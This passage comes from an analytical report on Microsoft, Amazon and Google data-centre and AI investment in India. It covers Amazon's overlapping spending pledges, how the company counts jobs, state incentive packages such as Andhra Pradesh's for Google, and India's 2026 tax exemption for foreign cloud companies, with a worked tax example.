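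| Sovereign Private Cloud, disconnected | Customer's or partner's site | Same site | Customer or partner |

Microsoft has raised the limit for a private installation from 16 servers per cluster to hundreds, and the servers can hold recent Nvidia GPUs. That is enough for a ministry to run an AI assistant on confidential files. Anyone can download the models Microsoft names for this use, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but a customer that wants a model available only through a cloud service has to send its data to that service. A customer with a private installation also has to buy its own equipment and hire people to maintain it, costs that cloud computing is meant to avoid.

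Microsoft's new data centres are therefore least useful to the customers with the strictest requirements. A defence agency that runs Azure Local without a connection, for example, needs no space in Hyderabad. The region is more useful to banks, insurers and government offices that must keep data in India but are willing to let Microsoft manage it.

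## Amazon: data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad within a wider plan

Amazon plans to spend a further $13 billion expanding its data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Andy Jassy announced the investment on 25 June 2026, after meeting Modi in New Delhi. It raised Amazon's planned spending in India for 2026–2030 to $48 billion, of which a little over $21 billion is for AI and cloud infrastructure. AWS opened its Mumbai region in 2016 and its Hyderabad region in November 2022, almost four years before Microsoft's region there opened to customers.

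When Amazon announced the plan, it did not say how the $21 billion would be split between the two cities or how many megawatts it would add. Past spending suggests that Mumbai is by far the larger region. AWS spent $3.7 billion there between 2016 and 2022, and Amazon says it had spent "more than $1.3 billion" in Hyderabad by the end of 2025.

Water use also differs widely between the two. In a fact sheet on its Indian operations, AWS (2026) reported that it withdrew 384 million litres in Mumbai in 2025 and 56 million in Hyderabad. The Mumbai total is just over a million litres a day, enough for about 23,000 office workers at India's usual planning figure of 45 litres each. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that none of its Indian data centres currently uses water for cooling. AWS may have changed its cooling since 2025, or the total may include other uses, such as construction.

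### What the other $27 billion pays for

Most of Amazon's pledge is for businesses other than cloud computing. On the day of the announcement, Jassy said that "a fair amount of our investment is in our marketplace business," according to Open's *PM Modi Welcomes Amazon’s $48 Billion India Investment*.

Besides the new warehouses and delivery stations, Amazon is expanding Amazon Now, which delivers groceries and other goods within minutes from small warehouses inside cities. Amazon (2026) plans to extend the service to more than 300 Indian cities and reports that orders have doubled every quarter since the service began. Fast delivery requires many small sites close to customers, so the expansion could be expensive. The pledge also covers Amazon's entertainment business, which includes Prime Video.

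Amazon said its original $35 billion would fund transport networks, digital payments and its "growing talent pool", as well as warehouses and data centres. The mention of staff makes it more likely that the pledge includes pay.

The only sum that Amazon attached to its delivery network in June was a recent $300 million investment in operations and delivery workers' well-being. Part of it funds Sammaan, a programme that offers insurance, road-safety measures and scholarships for workers' children. If $300 million is about a year's spending on the network, five such years would cost $1.5 billion, or 6% of the $27 billion. Faster expansion could multiply that several times and still leave most of the money for other things, probably including wages and technology.

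### How Amazon's pledges fit together

Amazon has announced seven sums for India since it opened the Hyderabad region, and most of them overlap.

| Announced | Sum | Period | Purpose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hyderabad launch in November 2022 | $4.4 billion | To 2030 | Cloud | Probably part of the $12.7 billion |
| May 2023 | $12.7 billion | To 2030 | Cloud, both regions | The unspent part is probably in the $48 billion |
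| June 2023 | $26 billion | Running total to 2030 | All businesses | Includes earlier money |
| January 2025 | $8.3 billion | To 2030 | Cloud, Mumbai | Part of the $12.7 billion |
| January 2025, signed in December | $7 billion | 14 years | Cloud, Hyderabad | Spending from 2026 to 2030 is in the $48 billion |
| December 2025 | $35 billion | 2026 to 2030 | All businesses | Part of the $48 billion |
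| June 2026 | $48 billion | 2026 to 2030 | All businesses | – |

The $26 billion figure, which Jassy gave Modi in Washington in June 2023, is the hardest to account for because reports differ on how much of it was new. DT Next's *Amazon commits to $15 billion India investment*, a Reuters story, reported that Amazon would add $15 billion to reach the total, implying that it had already invested about $11 billion. A later Reuters story, The Star's *Amazon raises investment in India to $26 billion by 2030* (2023), put the new money at only $6.5 billion. The smaller figure makes sense if the rest had already been announced. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon commits to invest $26B in India through 2030* (2023) listed an earlier $6.5 billion for online shopping and AWS's pledge from the previous month, which Reuters had converted from rupees as $12.9 billion. With the new $6.5 billion, these add up to $25.9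 billion.

By December 2025 Amazon put its investment in India so far at nearly $40 billion, well above the total it had planned to reach by 2030. Amazon probably changed how it counts, since the $40 billion includes employees' pay. Otherwise, having invested only $11 billion by June 2023, it would have had to spend about $29 billion in the next two and a half years. That is almost $12 billion a year, more than the $9.6 billion a year it plans now. The 2023 total therefore can't be compared with the later ones, and subtracting it from $35 billion or $48 billion would not show how much money is new.

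About $8 billion of the $35 billion pledge is for AI and cloud, and this may be what was left of AWS's $12.7 billion plan from 2023. That plan also runs to 2030, and Amazon describes the $21 billion as its total for AI and cloud, so it should include any unspent money from the 2023 plan.

A rough calculation supports this. If AWS had spread $12.7 billion evenly over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, it would have had five-eighths, or $7.9 billion, left at the end of 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because companies rarely spend evenly and Amazon has not published such a calculation. If it is not a coincidence, the $35 billion pledge contained no new cloud money, and AWS would be planning to spend about $25.7 billion in India between 2023 and 2030, the original $12.7 billion plus the $13 billion.

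AWS also counts more than capital expenditure as investment. When Amazon announced the $12.7 billion, it said the $3.7 billion already spent in Mumbai included the cost of maintaining and operating the data centres as well as building them. If AWS counts the $21 billion the same way, some of it will keep existing data centres running and add no capacity.

### The agreements with Maharashtra and Telangana

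AWS has an agreement with each state where it runs data centres. On 22 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, it exchanged a signed memorandum of understanding with Maharashtra for $8.3 billion of spending in the Mumbai region by 2030. According to Amazon (2025), this was part of the $12.7 billion plan, so it added nothing to the total.

The remaining $4.4 billion of the plan equals the amount AWS had pledged to invest in India by 2030 after it opened the Hyderabad region, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The $12.7 billion was therefore probably the Hyderabad pledge plus a new one for Mumbai, which would mean that a third of the total was already public when AWS announced it in 2023.

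Telangana's agreement dates from the same Davos meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon to invest Rs 60,000 Cr in Hyderabad* (2025) reported that AWS had agreed to invest ₹60,000 crore (about $7 billion at the time) in data centres in the state. AWS also asked for more land, and the state agreed to support the request, according to *Telangana secures investment worth Rs 600 billion from AWS*.

The two sides signed an agreement during a state investment summit on 8 and 9 December 2025. Free Press Journal's *Telangana government, Amazon Web Services sign agreement* (2025) described the $7 billion as "newly announced", although it matches the Davos sum. The report also gave a 14-year period for the investment. If spread evenly until about 2039, the investment would be $500 million a year, with only about $2.5 billion falling between 2026 and 2030.

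That is slightly less than the $3.1 billion AWS had left to spend in Hyderabad under its older plan, assuming the plan's $4.4 billion was all for Hyderabad and included the $1.3 billion spent there by the end of 2025. The agreement with Telangana may therefore have added little to AWS's spending before 2030. Its main effect could be on spending in the 2030s, which the $48 billion pledge doesn't cover.

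The agreements leave a large part of the $21 billion unassigned. Even if AWS spent all of the $8.3 billion for Maharashtra and the $7 billion for Telangana between 2026 and 2030, the total would be only $15.3 billion. It has already spent some of the Maharashtra money and can leave much of Telangana's until after 2030. Jassy discussed cloud investment with Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, during his June visit, but Amazon mentioned no new sum for the state in its account of the meeting.

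In mid-July 2026 AWS broke ground on a new data centre at Bharat Future City, a planned urban development outside Hyderabad. Hindustan Times' *CM Revanth lays foundation for ₹60,000-crore Amazon data centre* (2026) attributed the full ₹60,000 crore announced at Davos to this one project. The News Minute's *Foundation laid for new Amazon data centre in Telangana’s Future City* more plausibly described the site as part of that investment. Amazon already runs at least three data centres near Hyderabad. It gave no cost, capacity or opening date for the new one when it announced the groundbreaking.

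At the ceremony, Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, invited Amazon to invest ₹1 lakh crore (about $11 billion at ₹90 to the dollar) in the state by 2034 and promised monthly meetings on the company's investments. Amazon has not pledged that amount.

### What the new capacity offers customers

Indian customers could rent powerful AI servers from AWS before the latest pledges. In May 2025 AWS extended its service for reserving AI training servers to new regions. Customers could reserve servers with Nvidia chips in Mumbai and elsewhere, but they could reserve servers with Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator, only in the United States, according to AWS's *SageMaker Hyperpod Flexible Training Plans expands to new regions* (2025).

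AWS has since brought newer Nvidia servers to both regions. On 16 June 2026, nine days before Jassy's announcement, it made servers with eight Blackwell chips available in Mumbai. AWS says they offer up to twice the performance of the previous generation (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*, 2026). On 28 August, it added a more powerful version with eight Blackwell Ultra chips in Hyderabad (AWS, 2026).

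The main difference between the two is memory. To answer questions quickly, a server keeps a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in the memory attached to its chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Each Mumbai server has 1,440 gigabytes and each Hyderabad server about 2,100, so either can hold the whole model. The Hyderabad server then has roughly 1,100 gigabytes left over, two and a half times as much as the Mumbai one. It uses that space to keep track of the conversations it is handling, so having more lets it serve more people at once or work with longer documents.

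The Hyderabad servers are also better suited to training, because each can exchange 6.4 terabits a second with the others, twice the rate of those in Mumbai. AWS did not announce how many servers it had installed in either city. For a company that wants to train a large model, the number of servers matters more than the speed of each one.

Amazon also promises Indian customers access to Trainium, whose attraction is price. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* advertises 30 to 40% better price performance for Trainium2 than for two older types of Nvidia server, which means the same work should cost 23 to 29% less. But that is the seller's own comparison, and Mumbai's Blackwell servers deliver up to twice the performance of the newer of those two types, so a customer choosing between Trainium and Blackwell would need new figures. Moving to Trainium would also require adapting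 software written for Nvidia chips, which can take engineers weeks or months.

Trainium servers in India could give customers a larger supply of chips and a possible alternative to Nvidia if its servers are scarce or expensive. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, argues that they would spare companies from sending large training jobs abroad. This overstates the change, since customers could already train models in India on the Nvidia servers in Mumbai.

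Many businesses will never rent an accelerator directly, but they can use Amazon Bedrock, which gives them access to models from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta, on servers that AWS manages. As with Microsoft's Copilot, a model may process data stored in India elsewhere, so a bank with strict rules on where its data is processed would have to check where each Bedrock model runs.

### How Amazon counts jobs

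Amazon's most prominent target is to support 3.8 million jobs in India in 2030, up from about 2.8 million in 2024. Most of these people do not work for Amazon. The total combines four kinds of job:

- direct jobs, which are those of Amazon's own employees;
- indirect jobs at businesses that depend on Amazon's activity, such as a packaging supplier or a haulage firm;
- induced jobs, which exist because people in the first two groups spend their wages, for instance at a restaurant near a warehouse;
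- seasonal jobs, such as temporary packing work before the Diwali festival.

Amazon can count direct and seasonal workers from its own payroll records and those of its contractors. Economists estimate most of the other jobs with a model. They start with the company's spending, work out how much reaches suppliers and workers inside the country, and apply each industry's ratio of jobs to spending.

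The 2.8 million figure comes from Keystone Strategy, a consultancy that Amazon commissioned to estimate its effect on the Indian economy. Amazon calls the firm independent but is a repeat client, and Keystone has produced similar studies of Amazon in the United States and Europe. Keystone estimated that each dollar Amazon invested in the United States generated another $1.20 in the economy, and that Amazon supports nearly five million jobs there. None of this makes the Indian estimate wrong, but readers can't see how much of it depends on the model because Amazon's summaries of the study don't break down the 2.8 million by type.

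Another of Amazon's figures suggests that about half of the 2.8 million jobs it supported in 2024 were induced or seasonal. Amazon's economic impact page lists that total alongside 1.4 million direct and indirect jobs created since 2013. If the two counts are from about the same time, induced and seasonal jobs make up the other 1.4 million.

The wider definition affects whether Amazon kept its last jobs promise. In January 2020, Amazon (2020) planned to create one million direct and indirect jobs by 2025, on top of the 700,000 it had already created, which would have made 1.7 million. Amazon now gives the target as 2 million and says it exceeded this with 2.8 million "direct, indirect and induced jobs".

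| Figure | Jobs | Types included |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2025, as first announced | 1.7 million | Direct and indirect |
| Target for 2025, as Amazon later described it | 2 million | Direct and indirect |
| Count since 2013 | Over 1.4 million | Direct and indirect |
| Estimate for 2024 | 2.8 million | Direct, indirect, induced and seasonal |
| Target for 2030 | 3.8 million | Direct, indirect, induced and seasonal |

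Under the original definition, the published count is below both versions of the target. Amazon may have reached 1.7 million during 2025, but the 2.8 million figure is not evidence that it did.

The estimate also does not measure how many more jobs India has because of Amazon. If a family buys a kettle on Amazon instead of from a local shop, the packer's and driver's jobs count as supported, but studies of this kind do not normally subtract the hours the shop assistant loses. Amazon's net effect on employment could be positive, particularly if online shopping lets small producers reach new customers, but it must be smaller than 2.8 million jobs.

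Data centres contribute few of the permanent jobs. In 2023 AWS estimated that its $12.7 billion would support an average of 131,700 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at Indian businesses in the data-centre supply chain, including construction, telecoms and maintenance, or one job for every $12,000 AWS spends in a year. There are far fewer jobs inside the data centres. A training programme near Hyderabad, now in its fourth year, has taught 250 people to run data centres, and AWS has hired 110 of them.

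At the same ratio, the $13 billion that Amazon added in June would support more than 200,000 extra jobs a year. Yet Amazon kept the target of 3.8 million that it set in December, when it planned to spend $35 billion. Either the target already had room for the extra jobs, or Amazon expects to spend much of the new money on imported chips and servers, which support few jobs in India.

### Exports and small businesses

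The $80 billion export target is a cumulative total since 2015, when Amazon began helping Indian sellers reach customers through its foreign websites. These sellers had exported over $20 billion of goods by the end of 2025, so they need to export about $60 billion more in five years. That is about $12 billion a year, roughly six times their average over the first decade.

Amazon has a better record on exports than on jobs. Its export goal for 2025 was $10 billion, and sellers doubled it without an obvious change of definition. Amazon is also holding recruitment drives for manufacturers in more than ten industrial clusters, including the textile centres of Tirupur and Surat. Still, the export figure is the value of other businesses' sales, which Amazon only claims to have "enabled". Some of the 200,000 exporters would have found foreign buyers through another website or a wholesaler.

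The promise to bring "the benefits of AI" to 15 million small businesses is much vaguer. Only about 1.7 million sellers have ever used Amazon's Indian marketplace, so most of the 15 million must be businesses that Amazon reaches in other ways. Amazon says it has "digitised" 12 million small businesses, but that figure may include shops that only take payments through its app.

The possible benefits for sellers, at least, are clear. They can use one tool to generate a product listing from a short description or a photograph, and another to get answers to questions about running an online shop. Amazon (2025) reports that sellers worldwide accept about 90% of the generated listings with few or no changes. This suggests that the tool saves time, but it is not evidence of higher sales, and some sellers may accept a listing without reading it closely.

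Amazon has not explained what a business must do to count towards the 15 million. That figure could include a shopkeeper who tries the listing tool once as well as a manufacturer that uses AI every day. The Next Web's *Amazon to invest an extra $13bn in Indian cloud and AI* (2026) described Amazon's targets for 2030 as "easier to announce than to audit". This target is the hardest of them to audit because an auditor would first have to decide which businesses count.

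## State and national incentives for data centres

Andhra Pradesh has offered Google's hub up to ₹22,002 crore ($2.4 billion) in subsidies and tax relief, equal to a quarter of the project's ₹87,520 crore value in state documents. The central government has exempted foreign cloud companies from Indian income tax until 2047 on business they run from Indian data centres. Microsoft and Amazon can also use that exemption, but the incentives they receive from states are much less clear.

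### What Andhra Pradesh offered Google

The state cabinet approved the package on 10 October 2025, four days before Google announced its pledge. The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) listed many of the terms from the government order. The package has an overall limit, and some items in it also have their own.

| Item | What the state offers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
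| Land | 25% off 480 acres | None reported |
| Stamp duty and registration fees | Full exemption | None reported |
| Plant and machinery | 10% subsidy, for 10 years | ₹2,129 crore |
| State sales tax (GST) on construction | Full refund, for up to 10 years | ₹2,245 crore |
| State GST on leasing | Refund, for 10 years | About ₹1,745 crore |
| Price of electricity | ₹1 off each unit, for up to 15 years | ₹4,800 crore |
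| Electricity duty, transmission charges and a surcharge on renewable power | Full exemption, for 15 to 20 years | None reported |
| Water | 25% off, for 10 years | None reported |
| **Whole package** | | **₹22,002 crore** |

The capped incentives add up to about ₹10,900 crore, so the uncapped ones must make up the other half of the package. The land discount can only be a small part of that half. At the ₹50 lakh an acre that the state reportedly paid at Tarluvada, 480 acres would cost ₹240 crore, and a 25% discount would save ₹60 crore. The water discount must be even smaller if the hub uses air cooling. Most of the uncapped half must therefore come from the waivers of electricity duty, transmission charges and the renewable surcharge. Together with the ₹1 discount, these waivers probably make up about 70% of the package.

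According to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar* (2025), critics raised the most questions about the refund of GST during construction, although it is capped at only a tenth of the total.

The limits also make some of the incentives less generous than their percentages suggest. The 10% subsidy stops once the companies have bought about ₹21,300 crore of plant and machinery, a quarter of the project's cost. The state's half of GST on construction is normally 9%, so the refund would run out after roughly ₹25,000 crore of building work. Adani estimates that the buildings for the full gigawatt will cost about three times that.

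Google may not receive most of this money if the state lets Google's Adani and Airtel partners share in the incentives, as Raiden requested.

### What the power discount is worth

A "unit" on an Indian electricity bill is one kilowatt-hour. A hub drawing one gigawatt around the clock would use 8.76 billion units a year, so a discount of ₹1 a unit would save ₹876 crore ($97 million) a year. The News Minute put the industrial tariff at ₹5 to 7 a unit. At ₹6, the hub's annual bill would be about ₹5,260 crore before the discount, which would cut it by a sixth.

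At full load, the saving would come to ₹13,140 crore over 15 years, but the discount is capped at ₹4,800 crore, so it would run out after five and a half years. The first phase, at 400 megawatts, would use ₹350 crore a year. If the hub ran at 400 megawatts for three years and at a full gigawatt afterwards, the discount would last until the eighth year.

This undermines a safeguard in the order. The state offers the discount for ten years and will extend it by five more only if the project reaches its proposed investment and capacity. But a hub that grew on schedule would have used up the whole ₹4,800 crore before the extension began.

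Politicians have exaggerated the power subsidy. Deccan Herald reported that Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of neighbouring Karnataka, said Andhra Pradesh was giving Google "free electricity". He may have meant the waived duty and transmission charges, but Google would still pay for the power. Gudivada Amarnath, a former minister in Andhra Pradesh, put the subsidy at ₹1,000 crore a year, according to TaxTMI, a tax news site. That is close to the figure for a full gigawatt but doesn't account for the limit.

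Google may not buy its power from the local distributor. The state has created a licence that lets a large data centre act as its own electricity distributor and has approved one for the hub, according to Angel One's *Andhra Pradesh Grants Google 1st of its Kind Discom License*, a stockbroker's summary of a newspaper report. Holders of such licences can normally buy directly from power stations. The hub would then pay no retail tariff, so it is unclear what the ₹1 discount would apply to.

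### Why the cloud companies wanted a tax holiday

Google also wanted stable taxation, which only the central government could provide. Andhra Pradesh raised this, the company's main concern, with New Delhi before the deal, according to The South First, a news site covering southern India.

A country can normally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a fixed place from which it does business. An office clearly counts, and a rack of servers might, even if another company owns it. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026), an analysis by three tax lawyers, cites two Indian rulings that worried foreign companies. In 2007 a Delhi tribunal held that booking terminals in travel agents' offices gave the American company Galileo a permanent establishment. In 2018 a tax authority reached the same conclusion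 about MasterCard's processing machines, although an Indian subsidiary owned and maintained them. The rulings were based on who controlled the machines and whether the machines did the company's core work.

On that reasoning, a cloud company might owe Indian tax on part of its profit from a German customer if it served that customer from Visakhapatnam, but would owe India nothing if it did so from Singapore. Business Today (2026) named Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies with this concern.

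In September 2025 the central government's draft national data-centre policy proposed tax exemptions of up to 20 years for developers, tied to targets for capacity, energy efficiency and jobs, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Draft National Data Centre Policy offers 20-year tax exemption to spur investments* (2025). The Budget of February 2026 instead exempted the foreign companies that use the data centres. This exemption runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047, which is 21 years, although most accounts round it to 20.

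### Who qualifies

The government explained the rules in the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). A foreign company must meet four main conditions, none of which requires it to invest a minimum sum or create jobs:

- it buys data-centre services from an Indian company that operates a data centre in India;
- it does not own or operate any of that data centre's infrastructure or resources itself;
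- it sells to users in India only through an Indian reseller;
- it gives the tax authorities the information they ask for.

The Indian operator can be a subsidiary of the same foreign group. Finance ministry sources told Deccan Herald that the rules treat such subsidiaries and Indian-owned operators alike. If the rules had excluded subsidiaries, Microsoft and Amazon would have had to hand their existing data centres to another company to benefit.

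At first the central government also had to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name, and the Indian operator had to own the data centre. Parliament removed these requirements on 10 August 2026, with effect from the start of the exemption, and the president signed the change a week later (Outlook Business, 2026). An operator can now lease a data centre, which companies had asked for, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The change suits Google's plan, in which an Adani company builds the data centre and Google equips it. A Google subsidiary in India could lease the building, install the servers and act as the operator.

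The government can still tighten the terms. *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, as passed by the Lok Sabha (the lower house of parliament), lets ministers add further conditions by rule to its definition of an eligible data centre.

### A worked example

Suppose an American cloud group's Indian subsidiary runs a data centre that costs $100 million a year. The American parent buys all the computing and sells it as cloud services, for $240 million to customers outside India and $60 million to customers in India through the group's Indian reseller.

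India taxes the subsidiary and the reseller as it taxes any other domestic company. The main difficulty is the price the parent pays its subsidiary, because a group could set it so low that the subsidiary made no profit in India. The Budget therefore introduced a "safe harbour", under which tax officers will accept the price without detailed checks if the subsidiary charges its costs plus 15% ($115 million in this example).

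Most domestic companies can choose an income tax rate of 22%. A surcharge and a levy for health and education raise it to about 25.2%.

| Company | Income | Costs | Profit | Indian income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian subsidiary | $115 million from the parent | $100 million | $15 million | $3.8 million |
| Indian reseller | $60 million from Indian customers | $57 million, of which $55 million goes to the parent | $3 million | $0.8 million |
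| American parent | $240 million from customers abroad, $55 million from the reseller | $215 million, of which $115 million goes to the subsidiary | $80 million | None |

The group makes a profit of $98 million and pays India about $4.5 million in tax, or less than 5%. Without the exemption, tax officers might have argued that the parent had a permanent establishment in the data centre. If they had attributed half of the parent's $80 million profit to India and taxed it at the 38.2% that applies to large foreign companies, the tax bill would have risen by $15.3 million.

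The exemption costs India $15.3 million only if the group would have built the data centre there without it. If the group had chosen Singapore to avoid the risk, India would have collected only the reseller's $0.8 million. The exemption therefore loses revenue on data centres that companies would have built in India anyway and gains some on those they would otherwise have built abroad.

The tax India collects also depends on who owns the servers. The 15% markup applies to the subsidiary's costs, which include depreciation on any equipment it owns. If its accelerators depreciate by $100 million a year, it has to charge the parent another $115 million, and India collects another $3.8 million in tax. A parent that owned the accelerators would avoid this extra tax but could lose the exemption. Vasudevan and colleagues warn of "complications" if the foreign company owns some of the equipment,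 and the law doesn't define what it means to own and operate a data centre in which several companies have machines.

### What the exemption leaves open

The reseller rule only partly keeps domestic sales within India's tax net, which was the purpose the Press Information Bureau gave for it. In the example, Indian customers pay $60 million, but India taxes only the reseller's $3 million profit. Vasudevan and colleagues think a cloud company can argue that the exemption also covers what it earns from its Indian reseller. If the courts agree, companies will have a reason to keep their resellers' profits small, and tax officers will have to check the prices resellers pay their parent companies.

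The exemption is less certain for businesses that only use a data centre in the background, such as video streaming. A streaming service sells entertainment, and the lawyers doubt that storing its films on Indian servers should exempt all its subscription income from tax. Google plans to run YouTube, Search and Maps, as well as cloud services, from Visakhapatnam, so the uncertainty affects it more than most companies.

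A foreign company can also lose its protection through its conduct. In *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, an analysis by the law firm Trilegal, Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026) point out that a company could still have a permanent establishment if it has significant control over the servers, if its Indian reseller regularly negotiates contracts on its behalf, or if it lends the reseller its own staff. The first condition could be a problem for the hyperscalers, which normally manage their servers closely from abroad.

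### What Telangana, Maharashtra and other states offer

Microsoft's new region is in Telangana, and Amazon has data centres there and in Maharashtra. According to The News Minute, Maharashtra waives stamp duty for data centres, permanently exempts them from electricity duty, and takes ₹1 off each unit of power for five years.

Telangana has given less precise terms. The state government page *Industry outlook, Opportunity in Telangana*, from Invest Telangana, lists subsidised land and power, up to 50% off building fees, cheaper fuel for generators and supply from two power grids. Officials decide the land price case by case. Hyderabad News Hunt (2026) reported that the chief minister, Revanth Reddy, ordered a study in February 2026 of what other states offered. He also told officials to be generous to farmers who lose land, because land is a small part of what these companies spend.

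The resulting policy, for 2027 to 2031, sets stricter conditions for incentives. A data centre must get at least 51% of its power from round-the-clock renewable sources to qualify for the standard incentives, according to NYOOOZ's *Telangana plan links data-centre incentives to renewable power* (2026). The state also aims to assess or approve sites and power connections within 30 days in chosen areas, including Chandanvelly, where Microsoft has a site, and Bharat Future City, where Amazon is building.

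Gujarat offers more generous electricity incentives. India Briefing, a business advisory site, lists a discount of ₹1 a unit and a full refund of electricity duty, both for 20 years, with the same 51% threshold for green power. For a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts, ₹1 a unit is worth ₹88 crore a year. Before any limits, the total would be ₹438 crore over Maharashtra's five years, ₹1,314 crore over the 15 years in Google's package and ₹1,752 crore over Gujarat's 20 years.

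| State | Off the price of power | Electricity duty | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh (Google's hub) | ₹1 a unit, up to 15 years | Waived for at least 15 years | 25% off 480 acres |
| Gujarat | ₹1 a unit, 20 years | Refunded for 20 years | No stamp duty |
| Maharashtra | ₹1 a unit, 5 years | Waived permanently | No stamp duty |
| Telangana | Subsidised, rate not stated | Not stated | Subsidised, price set case by case |
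| Karnataka | Refund on green power, up to ₹1.25 crore | Waived for 5 years | 10% off up to 10 acres, outside Bengaluru |
| Tamil Nadu | Concessions on wind and solar power | Waived for 5 years | Up to 50% off for up to 10 acres |

Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Leads India With Most Attractive Data Centre Policy* (2026) reported that the ratings company S&P ranked Telangana's data-centre policy the most attractive in India in October 2026, before the new policy came out. Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and Gujarat were also among the leaders. Such rankings can miss the terms a state offers to a large project, which may go far beyond its published policy, as Andhra Pradesh's package for Google did.

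Andhra Pradesh has released a figure for its incentives, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have published its terms. Telangana and Amazon do not seem to have disclosed the price of the extra land Amazon requested or a list of concessions. Microsoft and Amazon can presumably claim whatever the state policies offer any data centre. It is not known whether they negotiated more, so nobody can say which of the three companies receives the most public money.

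### Would Google have come anyway?

States defend their incentives mainly by pointing to what other states offer. Uttar Pradesh and Haryana also adopted new data-centre policies in 2026, and a company with several acceptable sites can use one state's offer to bargain with another. An Andhra Pradesh official told The News Minute that Google's terms were standard. Most of the individual terms do appear in other states' policies, but the package is unusually large and long, and a Karnataka official said that his state refunds no GST.

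It is hard to tell whether the ₹22,002 crore in incentives changed Google's decision. They amounted to a quarter of the project's cost, which is a lot to give up, and Visakhapatnam had no established data-centre industry to attract the company. But Google also wanted a very large amount of land and an east-coast cable landing point away from Chennai, and few other cities could offer both.

The three companies had pledged $67.5 billion before the tax holiday was announced in the Budget, and only Amazon's extra $13 billion came afterwards. Most of the pledged money therefore did not depend on an existing exemption, though Google may have expected some such change because Andhra Pradesh had already taken up its case.

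If Google would have gone elsewhere without the package, the state's real cost is well below ₹22,002 crore, because without the hub the state would not have collected the GST it refunds or the electricity duty it waives. The clearest new costs are the machinery subsidy and the ₹1 discount, which total at most ₹6,929 crore, or about $51 million a year over 15 years. Waived transmission charges add to this, because the grid company still has to carry the power.

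Indian states' own taxes equal roughly 6 to 7% of their economies. At that rate, the $688 million of yearly local activity that Google expects from the hub would bring in about $45 million a year. On these rough figures, the state comes close to recovering the two clearest costs if the incentives persuaded Google to come. If Google would have come anyway, the state has given away up to $163 million a year for nothing.

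### Jobs and affordability

Supporters also expect suppliers to follow the data centres. The rack-assembly plant that Google announced in December 2026 is the best example so far, and Andhra Pradesh has signed agreements for many more data centres nearby. But these may not all be built, and more data centres would bring few permanent jobs.

There appears to be no independent estimate of the cost per job or the revenue lost. Dividing the package by the Human Rights Forum's count of 1,725 permanent posts gives ₹12.8 crore ($1.4 million) a job. Using the state's figure of 188,000 jobs gives ₹11.7 lakh ($13,000). The true cost is between the two, probably much nearer the first, because the Forum's count excludes jobs at suppliers and the state's total is implausible.

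The investor Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called the subsidy "very small" compared with the benefits and "huge high paying jobs", according to Business Today (2025). The permanent jobs may pay well, but there are too few to support his argument. Amarnath asked why the state had not demanded that Google open a development centre employing software engineers in return for the land and subsidies.

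Andhra Pradesh imposes job conditions on some companies. It gave the property firm Raheja 27 acres in Visakhapatnam for 99 paise, about one US cent, on condition that it create 15,000 jobs, The News Minute reported. Google's power discount depends on investment and capacity milestones instead. The state could reasonably have added a target for local suppliers or training, which a data centre can meet more easily than a jobs target.

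Kharge called the package an "economic disaster". He has a political interest in saying so, because opponents in Karnataka were attacking his government for losing the project. His argument about the state's finances is stronger. Andhra Pradesh had the largest revenue deficit of any Indian state in 2022–23, and by Kharge's figures it borrowed over ₹1.61 lakh crore in one year. Google's package averages about ₹1,470 crore a year over 15 years, less than 1% of that borrowing, so the state can afford one such package but not necessarily several.

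Andhra Pradesh may not be able to afford incentives like Google's repeatedly. If all nine gigawatts of data centres planned around Visakhapatnam received the same terms per gigawatt as Google, the total would be nearly ₹2 lakh crore, or about ₹13,200 crore a year. There is no evidence that the state has promised this, but later developers will know what Google received and may ask for the same.

Global Trade Alert's *India (Andhra Pradesh): Incentives approved for Raiden Infotech India Private Limited* (2025) lists the package as three "certainly harmful" measures. The group monitors trade policy and calls a measure "harmful" if it disadvantages foreign competitors. The label does not cover whether the people of Andhra Pradesh gain or lose.

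States could limit the bidding by agreeing on common terms, because an incentive that every state offers does not give any of them an advantage. The central government's draft policy of September 2025 was meant to bring the states' schemes into one national framework. But the policies states adopted in 2026 still differ widely, and each state has good reason to outbid the others for the next large project.

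## The pledges beside other investment and India's power supply

Amazon spent $78.7 billion on capital expenditure worldwide between July and September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is almost as much as Amazon, Microsoft and Google together plan to spend in India by the end of the decade. But the pledges are large compared with earlier investment in Indian data centres. All investors together put in $13 to 15 billion between 2020 and 2024, according to an estimate by the research company Rubix Data Sciences, cited in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030* (2026). That is at most $3 billion a year, while the three companies' AI and cloud plans average $11.6 billion a year until 2029.

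### Other investors' plans

Two Indian conglomerates have announced larger sums than any of the three American companies. The Adani Group plans to spend $100 billion on a 5 GW AI platform by 2035, IANS reported. Reliance, which owns oil refineries and India's largest mobile network, announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that it would invest ₹10 lakh crore (about $110 billion) over seven years. AirTrunk, the Australian data-centre operator, plans to invest more than $30 billion by 2030.

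| Investor | Sum | Period | Planned capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
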